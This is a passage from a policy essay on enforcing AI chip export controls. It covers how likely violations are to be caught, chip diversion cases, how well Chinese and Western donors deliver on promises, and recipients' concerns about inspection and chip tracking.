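To deter diversion when officials discover one case in five, the fine has to be more than five times the profit. In 2023, BIS fined the American company Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, which was then the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit is enough only if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

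The chance is probably much lower. CNAS researchers reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes the bureau as chronically short of staff and money, and says it mostly punishes violations after they happen. It also argues that looser controls require more checking. Under a total ban, any advanced chip in China is evidence of a violation, but once some buyers have licences, officials have to keep checking which chips belong to whom.

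Enforcement cases suggest that sellers often miss what outsiders find. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had sold the chips to another Chinese company and alerted the American government after learning of the discovery. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. That December, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and that one company had pleaded guilty. These cases are what one would expect if sellers have little to gain from checking more closely, but they do not prove that sellers deliberately ignored diversion, since smugglers also deceive sellers.

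The same conflict exists inside governments. The Commerce Department both promotes AI exports and polices them. If an official approves a large sale that later goes wrong, the department's record suffers in both roles. That may be one reason to let the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule, although neither has said so.

Aid donors lose no revenue by finding a problem, but they have to show voters or member governments that their projects succeed, which gives them another reason to avoid finding one. In 2020, the economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied World Bank payments to 22 countries that depended heavily on aid. When the Bank paid out money, deposits from those countries in offshore havens rose by about 7.5% of the amount paid. *The Economist* reported that senior Bank officials had blocked the study's publication. The Bank then published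 it, saying that its concerns had been about the strength of the evidence.

Checking can work when somebody insists on it. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. When villagers knew that a government audit was certain, rather than 4% likely, missing spending was about eight percentage points lower. A donor that wants honest results could pay for auditors who don't answer to the people running the project.

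Weak proof can defeat the purpose of a safety bargain, because a state that slows its own AI work in the false belief that a rival has done the same could put itself in danger. This should make providers motivated by safety the strictest checkers, as inspections under nuclear safeguards suggest. Even in a safety bargain, members' own declarations may not be enough. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that damages the ozone layer, were rising although countries reported almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China through further measurements, which did not need China's permission, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

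AI offers only a partial equivalent. Satellites can detect a huge data centre and its power supply, but an inspector needs the company's cooperation to check whether the model inside has passed a safety test. A provider motivated by safety has a reason to look for violations, but it may still keep quiet about one if exposing it would end a deal it values or embarrass an ally.

Barter needs the least outside checking because each side can inspect what it receives. Conditions that continue after the exchange, such as a promise to keep Chinese customers out, are harder to check.

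### Do providers deliver?

Few AI pledges are old enough to judge, so the best evidence on whether providers keep their promises comes from studies of aid. These studies have to separate pledges, which are only announced, from commitments, which are signed agreements, and disbursements, which are sums that have left the donor's account. Dreher and colleagues' yearly average for Chinese aid, for instance, counts commitments.

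In 2024, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared commitments with delivery for infrastructure in Southeast Asia. China had delivered about 33% of what it had committed, against 64% for Japan and 53% for the Asian Development Bank. China's large railway projects account for much of the gap. Some were only late, but others were cancelled or cut back after changes of government or long land disputes, so the recipient was sometimes partly responsible. Japan also builds railways in the region, which makes it a fairer comparison than a donor that mainly gives small grants.

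Western donors have broken large promises too. At Gleneagles in 2005, the G8 countries and other donors promised to raise annual aid to Africa by $25 billion by 2010. According to the OECD, the increase was about $11 billion. Rich countries also promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but didn't reach that figure until 2022.

Even then, estimates of the total differed widely. The OECD put climate finance for 2022 at $116 billion. The charity Oxfam estimated its true value at no more than $35 billion, because most of the money was loans, which recipients have to repay, and donors had counted projects only slightly related to the climate. AI pledges that include cloud credits or loans for chips could be disputed in the same way.

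The Lowy figures suggest that China falls further behind on large construction projects, but this evidence doesn't show that only one side keeps its word. The clearest difference is how easily anyone can check. The members of the OECD's aid committee report commitments and disbursements, so their failures appear in their own statistics. China doesn't report to the committee, and researchers at AidData, a laboratory at the American university William & Mary, have to piece together its lending from contracts, debt records and news reports. In 2021, AidData and other institutions published an analysis of 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. Every one of those contracts signed after 2014 contained a confidentiality clause, so a borrower that felt cheated could have trouble saying so in public.

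China's promise of weather warnings is easier to check than many of its loans, because anyone can ask the 30 countries' weather services whether they have the system. The dollar total that the 2024 American partnership announced is much harder to check.

### Sovereignty and secrecy

Recipients have good reasons to dislike inspections. A foreign official who enters a national data centre may learn about its customers, its security and perhaps the government's own work. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing AI through compute. They also warn that strict controls give countries a reason to build their own supply chains, which would leave the provider with nothing to inspect.

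The fear is strongest when the means of checking is built into the product. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden "backdoors". Nvidia denied that they did. A buyer can't easily confirm whether a chip only reports its location or also lets a foreign government switch it off.

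One reply is to collect less information. A timed signal can show that a chip is in Malaysia without revealing the building or the user, and Belfield's puzzle would show that a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing and have governments review their controls regularly. The reply is sound for location, but for workloads it depends on methods that researchers haven't finished, so a recipient that agrees today has to accept more intrusion than is necessary in theory.

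The recipient's own regulators could also do the checking and share the results. Malaysia has tried something like this by requiring companies, since July 2025, to get a permit before they re-export American AI chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Both countries nevertheless appear on the list of November 2026. American officials can answer that Megaspeed still operated in both. But a government has less reason to fund more enforcement if its existing efforts don't earn the country easier access.

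A provider can offer easier access to recipients that accept closer inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created such a scheme for data centres. An approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it accepted vetting, regular reporting and visits. This is fairer than inspection alone, since the recipient gets chips faster in return. The scheme is less attractive to a government that objects to foreign inspectors on principle.

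The complaint about unequal treatment is the hardest to answer, because it is largely true. The US government demands to know who uses a data centre in Jakarta, but the Indonesian government can't find out how many licence applications for Indonesia are pending or why officials refused one. American law keeps individual applications confidential to protect companies' business secrets. The House committee's release of the licences for China in November showed how much the public normally doesn't see. BIS could publish quarterly totals for each country of the chips requested, approved and shipped. Where a country has only one large buyer, it could delay the figures by a year to avoid exposing that company's plans.
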